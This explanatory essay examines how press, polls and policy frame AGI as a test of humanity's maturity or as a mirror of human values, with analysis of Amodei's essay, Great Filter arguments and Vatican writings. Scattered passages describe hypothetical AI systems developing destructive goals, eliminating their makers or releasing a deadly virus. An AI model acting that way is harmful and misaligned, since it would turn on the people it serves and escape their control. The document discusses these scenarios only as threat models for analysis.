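# AGI as a test of civilisation: press framing, public opinion and policy attention

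## Frames, agendas and polls: the concepts needed

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". Politicians, company leaders, writers and journalists often talk about advanced AI in this way, as a trial of whether humanity is mature enough to survive its own power. Others call AI a mirror that shows people what they value. A reader who meets such language may have to judge four claims about it:

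- The language is common in the press.
- The public shares the worry behind it.
- Hearing it changes people's opinions.
- It moves governments to act.

Claims about press framing, public opinion and policy each need their own evidence. A count of news articles can establish how common the language is, but not how readers interpreted it. A poll can show that people worry about AI, but not that the worry came from Amodei's writing, which most of them may never have read. An experiment in which a paragraph shifts people's answers by a few points does not show that such language influences legislation.

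### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The term covers a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a deep recession.

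Few writers keep to these meanings. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser writes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate scales. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, so on his view AGI has existed for some years.

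OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra prompted Musser's article. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI has published two definitions. Its charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that the charter's definition depends on a judgement about which work has value, and that "smarter" doesn't specify which humans, or at what. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called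 AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, agree that the term is vague and argue that this benefits companies, which can shape the definition to suit their finances.

So a headline announcing AGI can be true on one definition and false on another. Inconsistent terms also make headlines harder to count. Amodei builds his argument around "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That definition is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and a newspaper search for "AGI" could miss an article about his essay.

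Polls have a worse version of the problem, because respondents use their own definitions, which nobody sees. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots and science fiction. If a poll asks these people whether "AI" threatens humanity without defining it, some will be judging ChatGPT and others will be judging robots from science fiction.

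Defining AGI for respondents helps, but their answers then depend on the definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI professionals, defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, a much higher bar than matching skilled people. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey posted online in 2025, left "artificial general intelligence" out of its questionnaire and coined a new term, because the researchers feared that the phrase would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions. Percentages from the two surveys are not directly comparable because the respondents were answering different questions.

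The term "existential risk" is also used broadly. Amodei's list of civilisational dangers includes mass unemployment as well as AI systems that turn on humanity. A poll respondent who expects AI to do enormous damage may be thinking of job losses rather than extinction.

### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests how to understand and respond to it. The usual account, in the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war. Journalists picked out civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

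The four parts fit an AI headline reasonably well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered Amodei's essay under the headline "Anthropic's warning to the world". In the opening sentence, Amodei warns that superhuman intelligence will cause "civilization-level damage" without "smart, speedy intervention". The problem is the damage, the cause is superhuman AI combined with a failure to act, and the remedy is intervention of an unspecified kind. The moral judgement is less explicit. The headline presents Anthropic as the responsible party raising the alarm, whereas a less friendly editor might have stressed that Anthropic builds the technology. Amodei's line about the test, quoted near the top of the article, puts the moral burden on the whole species.

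Quartz quoted the same line from the same essay but judged the speaker differently, describing a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". In Fortune, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) put the key words in quotation marks and recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. A researcher who searched for "test" would count the three articles as identical hits, although only one opens by relaying the warning roughly as Amodei meant it.

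In the test frame, AGI is a trial that humanity passes or fails according to its maturity, wisdom or character. In the mirror frame, AI reflects human values, conduct or knowledge. A text can use either frame without all four of Entman's parts, since he allowed that a frame may lack some of them. He also stressed what frames leave out. He wrote that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, news coverage presented two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

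Entman located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. He noted that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers. People who infer public opinion from press coverage often overlook this point.

### Framing effects and agenda-setting

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how an issue is presented, with the facts held constant. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble. The certain option was chosen by 72% when it read "200 people will be saved", but by 22% when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

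Two arguments about AI rarely differ only in wording. An article that calls AGI a test of character and one that calls it a business opportunity also differ in content, so an experimenter who compares them is varying emphasis and will find it hard to keep the facts equal. Survey questions can vary emphasis too, and it may not be obvious which answer is the public's real opinion. Entman cites research on AIDS in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

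Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and governments think important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) reported a test of this idea. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's political information.

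Voters' priorities closely matched the emphasis in the media. The correlation was +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters simply followed news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than news about the candidate they leaned towards.

The headline figures slightly overstate the support for the theory. The coverage tables name only five policy issues, and a correlation over so few points is more likely to come out near +1 by chance than one over fifty. The correlation also varied widely between outlets. It was .96 for prominent items in the New York Times and .30 for those in Time and in Newsweek.

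To see how agenda-setting differs from a framing effect, imagine a year of heavy AI coverage after which more people name AI among the country's main problems, with the balance between supporters and opponents of regulation unchanged. That is the pattern agenda-setting predicts. If two groups read differently worded versions of one article and then disagree about regulation, that is a framing effect. The first kind of change concerns salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, for instance when they vote. (Entman uses the same word for how noticeable a piece of information is within a text.)

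McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting. Coverage may drive concern, but the two can also rise together because editors follow their readers' interests or because everyone is reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought these rival explanations implausible in their case. Few voters saw a presidential candidate in person, so they had little besides the media to go on. None of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, which made it unlikely that editors were following the town's tastes. That defence is much weaker for AI. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 36% of US adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day. A translator who loses work to a chatbot can start worrying without reading any coverage, and a striking new model can prompt headlines and private arguments in the same week. Interviewing the same people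 repeatedly shows whether coverage rose before concern did, but both may still be responding to the same event at different speeds. Randomly assigning people to read or not read the coverage is the stronger test.

Governments have their own agendas. Policy attention is the time and space that legislators and officials give an issue, and researchers measure it by counting mentions, hearings, bills or replies to letters. Attention may not produce policy, since a committee can hold ten hearings and pass nothing. It can also influence press coverage, because journalists report on hearings.

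### Counting texts and sampling people

Content analysis is the coding of texts by fixed rules so that researchers can count frames or topics. In the Chapel Hill study, for example, McCombs and Shaw sorted campaign news into 15 categories and classed a television story as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the three lead stories. Agreement between their coders exceeded .90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the counts depended little on who did the coding. Such agreement shows that coders applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules capture what readers notice. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative statements as if all of them carried equal weight. Such a count gives a mention of extinction in the last paragraph of an article about share prices the same weight as one in a front-page headline.

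Poll results depend on who answers. A probability-based panel recruits its members at random from the whole population, in the United States usually by drawing home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often attracted by advertisements or rewards, whose answers the pollster then weights to resemble the population. In 2021 Pew Research Center compared three samples of each kind, 29,937 adults in all, with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

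One problem with online opt-in polls is that some people answer at random for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024. In it, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. Bogus respondents tend to answer yes whatever the question, so a yes-or-no question on whether AI will wipe out humanity could get many yeses from people who never read it. Chatbots could in principle fill in surveys too. Researchers whose work was covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that this was not yet happening, though two of them work for Prolific, which recruits survey participants.

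Samples of volunteers can mislead even when people answer honestly. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found that a Prolific sample that closely matched the census on age and sex still answered questions about AI substantially differently from a nationally representative sample. People who sign up for online studies may see computers differently from people who do not.

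Opt-in polls and randomly recruited polls may give similar results when they ask what all adults think about a topic, said Courtney Kennedy, who runs survey methods at Pew Research Center, in its *Q&A* on the subject. Opt-in polls are wrong more often about young adults and about rare behaviours or beliefs. Random recruitment also has limits. In the survey behind Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the sampled panel members took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

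Most published polls state their sampling method in a note at the end. YouGov, for example, states at the end of *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that respondents came from its opt-in panel. A margin of error reported for such a sample deserves suspicion. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. Langer presented AAPOR's statement at the association's own annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026).

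## Recognising AGI described as a test of humanity's maturity

To count how often the press describes AGI as a test of humanity's maturity, researchers first need a rule for recognising that description. Searching for the word "test" is unreliable, because articles about AI also use it for exams, benchmarks and product trials. The idea is older than today's AI companies, and the writers who developed it had different dangers in mind.

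### From Sagan to Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a May 1978 article for Smithsonian magazine, that humanity was passing through a "technological adolescence". The dangers he had in mind included nuclear arsenals, hostility between nations, food shortages and environmental damage, but not AI. He used the idea to argue that governments should fund a search for radio signals from other civilisations. Any signal, he reasoned, would probably come from a society far more advanced than ours, since one slightly less advanced would have no radio astronomy. Even before anyone decoded it, the signal would prove that a civilisation can survive the dangerous period.

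Sagan used the same reasoning in his novel *Contact*. In a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, people conclude from an alien message that technological civilisations do not inevitably destroy themselves, and many consider this the best news in a long time. In the film version, a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to the aliens, and she says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei opens his essay with that scene and wishes he had the aliens' answer.

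In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that the absence of aliens is a warning. Life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, he reasoned, so some advanced civilisations should spread across their galaxies and visibly change them. Astronomers see no sign of this among roughly a billion trillion stars. At least one step between dead matter and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity has already been lucky if the improbable step is in the past, for example at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

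In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposed that AI is this filter. He argued that civilisations develop AI much faster than they learn to live on several planets. In the meantime, automated weapons could start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence could eliminate its makers once it no longer needs them. He suggested that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years.

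In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compared humans facing the prospect of rapidly self-improving AI to small children playing with a bomb, because their power so far exceeds their maturity. Each of the many children has a separate trigger, and there is no adult to call. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay published in Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan credits Bostrom's book with bringing fringe internet philosophy into mainstream discussion.

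Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom. Ord writes that if a species' lifespan of a million years were scaled to a human life of eighty, humanity would now be about sixteen. He also suggests judging humanity as one would a person, by virtues such as prudence and patience. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI whose goals conflict with human ones at one in ten, the largest of any risk he considered.

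### Amodei's essay and its reception

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* applies Sagan's phrase to AI. It calls the coming rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and questions whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

Most of the essay, however, reads more like a security briefing. Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a major state on national security in about 2027, when a new country appears with 50 million inhabitants. They are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He then lists five things the adviser should worry about.

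| Risk | What Amodei fears | Main remedies he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems develop destructive goals or personalities during training | Training on written principles, research into models' inner workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | AI guides an unskilled person through making a biological weapon | Filters on AI output, transparency laws with targeted rules later, vaccines and other biological defences |
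| Misuse for seizing power | A government, above all China's, or an AI company uses AI for repression or conquest | No chip sales to China, AI for the defence of democracies, limits on its use against their own citizens, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | AI displaces half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and wealth concentrates | Better data, reassignment of staff, philanthropy, progressive taxation |
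| Indirect effects | Biology advances too fast to manage, people depend on AI or lose their sense of purpose | Help from trustworthy AI in foreseeing problems |

Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and he rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people. He also warns against discussing AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He returns to the language of trial in the closing part, "Humanity's test", where he imagines the same story happening on thousands of worlds. In each, a species survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons, then faces its final challenge, machines that think. He writes that humanity's survival depends on its character and determination, "our spirit and our soul".

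The remedies don't depend on describing AI as a test of humanity. People can support or oppose a ban on chip sales whether or not they accept that description.

Press coverage repeated the essay's line about a test but left out much of its policy advice. Axios, which received the essay before publication, followed that line with six groups of warnings, mostly in Amodei's own words. Under "Call to action" it listed only one remedy, the duty of wealthy people to help. In Fortune, Kahn pointed out that Amodei had given most of the warnings before. The remedies Kahn reported were mainly philanthropy, reassigning workers and progressive taxation. He also called the essay partly a "novella-length marketing message", because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to businesses, though he did not think Amodei was insincere.

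Neither article mentioned transparency laws or the ban on chip sales to China, which Amodei calls perhaps the most important single action available. A UIC Law Library review, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, summarised his view by comparing humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar, who will either mature or "flame out".

### The four parts of the frame

The framing of AGI as a test has four parts, each of which leaves something out: a single subject, a trial the subject cannot refuse, a pass-or-fail result, and a verdict on character as well as skill.

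In this framing, the test-taker is "humanity", "our species" or "we". O'Sullivan objects that such language hides who makes the decisions. The political question, in his view, is "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build". He argues that company leaders who warn of extinction while building the technology present themselves as humanity's guardians, which makes democratic debate look like a luxury. His best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned and board members resigned. Directors, employees and a funder had decided who would run a company whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity.

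Amodei's essay partly answers this objection. In the section on seizing power, he names particular governments and then AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. And if a catastrophe could kill everyone, "we" accurately describes the people at risk, though not the people in charge. When a writer says that humanity must show restraint, it helps to ask which company or government would have to do what.

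The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the idea that AI's rise to power is inevitable. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, which DoNews published in Chinese translation as *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026), he said that AI would probably surpass people within ten years if the race continued. But he said that the people driving the race reduce their own responsibility when they call this inevitable. He said humans were still in control and could develop AI somewhat more slowly.

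The objection applies to Amodei's essay, which calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026. He argued in the essay that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it almost as quickly. He also argued that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back, because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. The most he thought feasible was to deny those states chips for a few years so that democracies could take more care.

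That argument explains why no single company or country can avoid the test, but not why humanity as a whole can't. If humanity had one character and one will, it could decide to wait. The obvious reply is that it has no single will, which is why Bostrom gave each child a trigger. But then the result depends on whether rivals can make and enforce agreements, and they can learn little about how to do that from appeals to the spirit of the species.

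O'Sullivan also thinks the sense that AGI is inevitable is manufactured, partly because researchers have been promising since the mid-twentieth century that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. That point is weaker now that AI has met several older definitions of AGI.

A speaker can describe AGI as a test of humanity without believing it is inevitable. In the same interview, Harari treated the technology as something people can refuse, though they must still make a choice about it. He said that people often choose well only when they have their backs to the wall, and that the next few years are humanity's last chance to choose. He compared the situation to having one wish left out of a hundred and said humanity should use it to wish for wisdom.

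Amodei's closing section describes two outcomes of the test, a "beautiful society" or "slavery and destruction". The five risks he discusses could also lead to many outcomes in between. AI could cause mass unemployment without ending democracy, or help a terrorist kill millions while civilisation survives. Some countries could become permanent dictatorships while others do not. Describing only two outcomes makes a better story, but it gives legislators no way to compare policies that prevent different harms.

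Describing AGI as a test of maturity implies that people who fail it were immature, reckless or unwise. An engineer, by contrast, can fail to make a bridge stand up without being a bad person. The description leaves little room for luck. Amodei fears that a disturbed loner might use AI to release a plague, and he notes that even a very rare motive needs to appear only once. Such an attack would reveal little about the character of the other eight billion people. Writers may also judge backwards, calling humanity mature if it survives and immature if it doesn't. A claim about maturity is informative only if the writer says beforehand what mature conduct would look like.

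### A checklist and three passages

Four questions separate the test frame from similar language:

1. Is the subject humanity as a whole, rather than a country, a company or a profession?
2. Does the passage present a trial or a choice that humanity cannot avoid?
3. Does it offer two broad outcomes, such as survival and ruin?
4. Does the outcome depend on maturity, wisdom or character, and not only on technical skill or good rules?

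A passage uses the frame if the answer to all four questions is yes. The question about character is the most useful for excluding plain risk warnings, which can describe a danger to everyone without judging anyone. The question about the subject excludes language about a race, in which one side wins and another loses. Hype usually fails the questions about outcomes and character. For example, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" without describing it as a test of anyone. The questions work best on single passages, because one article can contain several frames.

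Amodei's line about character, spirit and soul meets every condition when read with the sentence around it. A species faces a challenge that comes to every world that develops technology, and the species' character decides whether the outcome is the good society or destruction.

Garrett's conclusion is a harder case. He writes that consciousness may last in the universe only if "strict global regulatory measures" succeed. He thinks that every biological civilisation will face the problem, and he has survival and collapse in view. But he asks for regulation and does not discuss humanity's wisdom or virtue. By the checklist this is a risk warning. Some coders would treat the willingness to regulate as a form of maturity and answer differently, so a research team should settle the point before it starts counting. (Garrett also writes that the search for aliens holds up a mirror to humanity,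 which belongs to the mirror frame.)

The third passage clearly does not use the test frame, although it comes from Amodei's own essay. He says that when AI can build its own successors, democracies must make sure "it is not an authoritarian country that gets to this loop first". The subject is one group of countries and failure means coming second, so this is race language. A coder who labelled the whole essay "test frame" would miss the race language.

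### Can other civilisations tell us anything?

People can predict that a teenager will probably reach adulthood because they have seen what happened to many others, but nobody has seen a civilisation grow up. Sagan acknowledged in 1978 that we have information about only one civilisation and cannot know its future. Amodei makes clear that his thousands of worlds are imaginary.

The analogy also relies on assumptions that may not hold. Teenagers mature partly through biology, usually with adults nearby, and their most reckless years come to an end. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that civilisations have a dangerous stage that ends in the same way. It suggests that advanced life may be rare because of "the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe" rather than any single barrier. If so, a species that survived AI would face further hazards rather than a safe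 adulthood.

Even if the radio message Sagan hoped for arrived, it would show only that survival is possible, which is all Sagan claimed. It would not show whether survival is common, because only survivors can send messages. The adolescence analogy therefore cannot be used to forecast humanity's chances. At most, it illustrates the claim that destructive power is now growing faster than the ability to control it, and that claim needs evidence from Earth.

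The Great Filter argument seems more promising, because it starts from an observation. Garrett connects the silence to AI with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending radio signals at a given time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life appears, and then by *L*, the number of years for which a civilisation keeps transmitting. Garrett takes 0.1 for the astronomical terms combined and 0.1 for the fractions concerning life, intelligence and technology. That gives

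N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at once, and it is no surprise that astronomers have found none.

This shows that a short lifespan is compatible with the silence, but so are many other explanations. Garrett calls his value for the biological fractions optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the combined fraction were one in ten million, the expected number of civilisations would be only 0.01 even if each lasted a million years. Garrett's lifespan of 100 to 200 years comes from his assumption that AI destroys civilisations before they can spread to other planets, rather than from astronomy.

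Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in the past, in the evolution of life and intelligence. This is hard to confirm from the history of life, and he used a puzzle about locks to explain why. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. On the rare occasions when all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, the time evolution took to complete a step on Earth doesn't show how improbable that step was.

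Others have argued that the filter lies ahead. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence. Under this rule, people should think they are more likely to live in a world with many observers in their position than in one with few. More civilisations would reach our stage if the filter were ahead of us than if it were behind us, so the rule favours a filter ahead. In the post's simplified example, the world with the filter ahead is three times as likely as either of two worlds with the filter behind. But the argument doesn't identify the filter, and would apply equally well to nuclear war.

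AI is an awkward candidate for the filter. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, defines the filter as whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales". A superintelligence that killed its makers and then colonised the galaxy would fit that description, so it would have got through the filter even though its makers had not. Astronomers would be as likely to notice it as to notice any other galactic civilisation.

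Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. His explanation therefore works only if the machines die too. He says a nuclear war could destroy both humans and machines, but he also imagines a superintelligence releasing a deadly virus. That AI would survive and could still expand.

One reply is that AI systems might not want to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers a version of this from a writer named Popov, who attributes the urge to expand to human motives such as prestige. The paper answers that whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce its risk of destruction would have good reason to send out probes, possibly small and quiet ones. Quiet probes would explain why astronomers see nothing, but they would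 weaken Garrett's case, since the lack of signals would no longer be a sign that civilisations had died.

The filter is also too large for even a very deadly AI transition to explain most of it. Hanson considered a case in which only one world in a million at our stage avoids disaster, and he noted that most of the filter would still need another explanation. A million is tiny compared with a billion trillion stars. Whatever explains the rest of the filter is probably in the past.

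Hanson also cited a paper by Sagan and the astronomer William Newman, who argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or outgrow aggression and territorial ambition, which would explain why none has conquered the galaxy. This would have to hold almost without exception to account for much of the silence, since a single expansionist civilisation could spread. Hanson found no reason in the social sciences to expect that and called such theories closer to "wishful thinking".

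The Great Filter is poor support for the idea that AGI tests humanity's maturity. If AI stopped practically every civilisation, cautious ones presumably failed along with reckless ones, and humanity would have little reason to expect its own character to change the result.

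## Recognising AI described as a mirror of human values

Writers who call AI a mirror may be making any of three claims:

- The copying claim: AI reproduces patterns in human data, including prejudices.
- The values claim: AI shows what a society values, through what the society builds and permits.
- The upbringing claim: AI will turn out as well as the people who raise it, like a child.

The claim that an AI copies human prejudices can be true even if the AI is a poor guide to what a society values. For example, a hiring program might copy the prejudices of past managers in a country whose voters and courts reject those prejudices.

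Searching for the word "mirror" wrongly picks up Garrett's remark about the search for aliens and misses writers who use "reflection" instead. Restating each sentence without the metaphor works better. If the restated sentence is about data, it counts as the copying claim. If it is about the choices of governments, companies or buyers, it counts as the values claim, and if it is about teaching or setting an example, it counts as the upbringing claim. When no specific claim remains, as with "AI holds up a mirror to us all", the coder should record the claim as unspecified.

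### Vallor's backward-facing mirror

In *The AI Mirror*, Shannon Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that AI promises a new future but reproduces the past, including its errors and biases. Her book is the fullest statement of the claim that AI copies the human past. AI systems learn from records of what people have written and done, find the dominant patterns and extend them. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, quote her description of AI as "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". They apply the point to hiring, criminal sentencing, insurance and medical diagnosis as well as to chatbots.

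AI also reflects only part of the human past. Vallor told Nonprofit Quarterly that its training data heavily overrepresent men, English speakers, the Global North and the wealthy. She compared the intelligence of the billions of people left out to light that falls outside the mirror.

Vallor's main worry is that people will mistake the partial record reflected by AI for objective truth, or for a guide to what they could become. According to Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, the most original part of the book is its contrast between AI, which extrapolates from the past, and humans, who can imagine futures with no precedent in the data. Vallor illustrates bad and good ways of looking in the mirror with Narcissus, who fell in love with his reflection and could not leave it, and Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who holds a mirror to examine herself and learn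 from the past.

The copying claim is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers can give a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare its preferences with the employer's past decisions. A match would support the claim. A bias absent from those decisions would count against it, as would useful work that goes well beyond anything in the data.

Vallor sometimes combines the claim that AI reflects human values with the claim that it reflects its training data. Physics World quotes her as writing that AI mirrors tell us "what we prioritize, find good, beautiful or worth our attention". Her evidence is that people record what they care about and AI learns from the records. The inference is weak where only some people did the recording, as she acknowledges.

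Smith and Bakiner note in their review that Vallor's book offers little guidance on governing AI, and Lee, in another review, would have liked more concrete proposals for institutions and design. Vallor mainly proposes cultivating virtues such as honesty, humility and justice among engineers, entrepreneurs and policymakers.

### Why Vallor objects to "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, an essay for Noema, Vallor (2024) recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in September 2023 why he called systems without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence "superhuman". Bengio, who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI, uses the word for AI that beats people at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this treats a person as a versatile machine for completing tasks.

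Vallor argues that "superhuman" means human to a greater degree. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people, and flight alone does not make Superman superhuman, since a rocket can fly too. He deserves the word because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. If people apply the word to a productive machine that feels nothing, they imply that productivity is what matters about being human. She traces this view through the industrial age, when those who wanted the most output from workers encouraged them to see themselves as inefficient machines, and labour and human rights movements resisted in the name of dignity and justice.

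Vallor thinks people may resist again. The philosopher Albert Borgmann observed that home cooking gained prestige after the microwave oven made it unnecessary, and she hopes AI will have a similar effect on learning and art. She would like schools to stop training children to produce expected answers, and AI developers to automate dull work such as filling in tax forms.

Vallor's account of the word "superhuman" is too narrow. AI researchers often use it for a single ability, as Agüera y Arcas did when he applied it to a pocket calculator, without implying anything about what people are worth. Vallor relies on history and examples to argue that talk of "superhuman" AI degrades people, but this is a claim about effects, so an experiment could test it. One group would read about "superhuman AI" and another about "AI that outperforms people at many tasks", and both would say how much they value,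 for example, the work of a nurse.

### The religious version

Christian tradition already treats human beings as a reflection, because Genesis describes them as made in the image of God. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, presents human intelligence as a reflection of divine intelligence. It calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" because human minds design it and train it on human material. The phrase appears in a warning against idolatry, which argues that someone who turns to AI as a greater being ends up worshipping humanity.

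The note also makes the copying claim when it describes technological products as reflecting the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. It makes the values claim in its closing pages, where the departments quote Francis as saying that how people use AI to include the vulnerable "will be the true measure of our humanity". This comes close to the test frame, especially as the note also asks whether progress is making people "more mature spiritually". But the passage does not make humanity's survival depend on the answer.

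Testing the claim that AI mirrors human values requires first saying which choices would show which values. Otherwise nothing could count against the claim, because a reading aid for blind people could be taken as proof that society is kind and a round of layoffs as proof that it is greedy. Good evidence would be that the AI a country builds, funds and permits matches the priorities its people express elsewhere. The claim fails if only a few people made the choices. The Vatican itself raises this problem in *Antiqua et Nova*, which warns that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI.

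Leo XIV, Francis's successor, has used the metaphor in several ways. In a message to a forum on AI, he hoped for an AI that "reflects the Creator's design" (Leo XIV, 2025), which is a wish about what AI should be like. A few months later, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026) warned that people who replace friends with AI surround themselves with "a world of mirrors", where everything is made "in our image and likeness", and no longer meet anyone who differs from them. This warning concerns flattery and fits none of the three claims. Evidence that chatbots agree too readily with their users would support it, but a study of biased hiring would be irrelevant. The message also makes the copying claim, in a passage on stereotypes in training data.

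Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), followed in May 2026. This formal letter of church teaching is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. In it, Leo wrote that "new forms of dehumanization" threaten human dignity, according to *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Stanton, 2026). The Vatican has drawn on the encyclical for the theme of Lent 2027, which is that people should accept their limits instead of dreaming of a humanity without any.

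Other recent papal statements are mostly about power. In August, Pope Leo XIV warned that AI could become a form of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). In December, he asked Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace" (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*). Coders therefore cannot assume that a papal statement about AI uses the mirror frame.

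### Humanity as parent, or as baby

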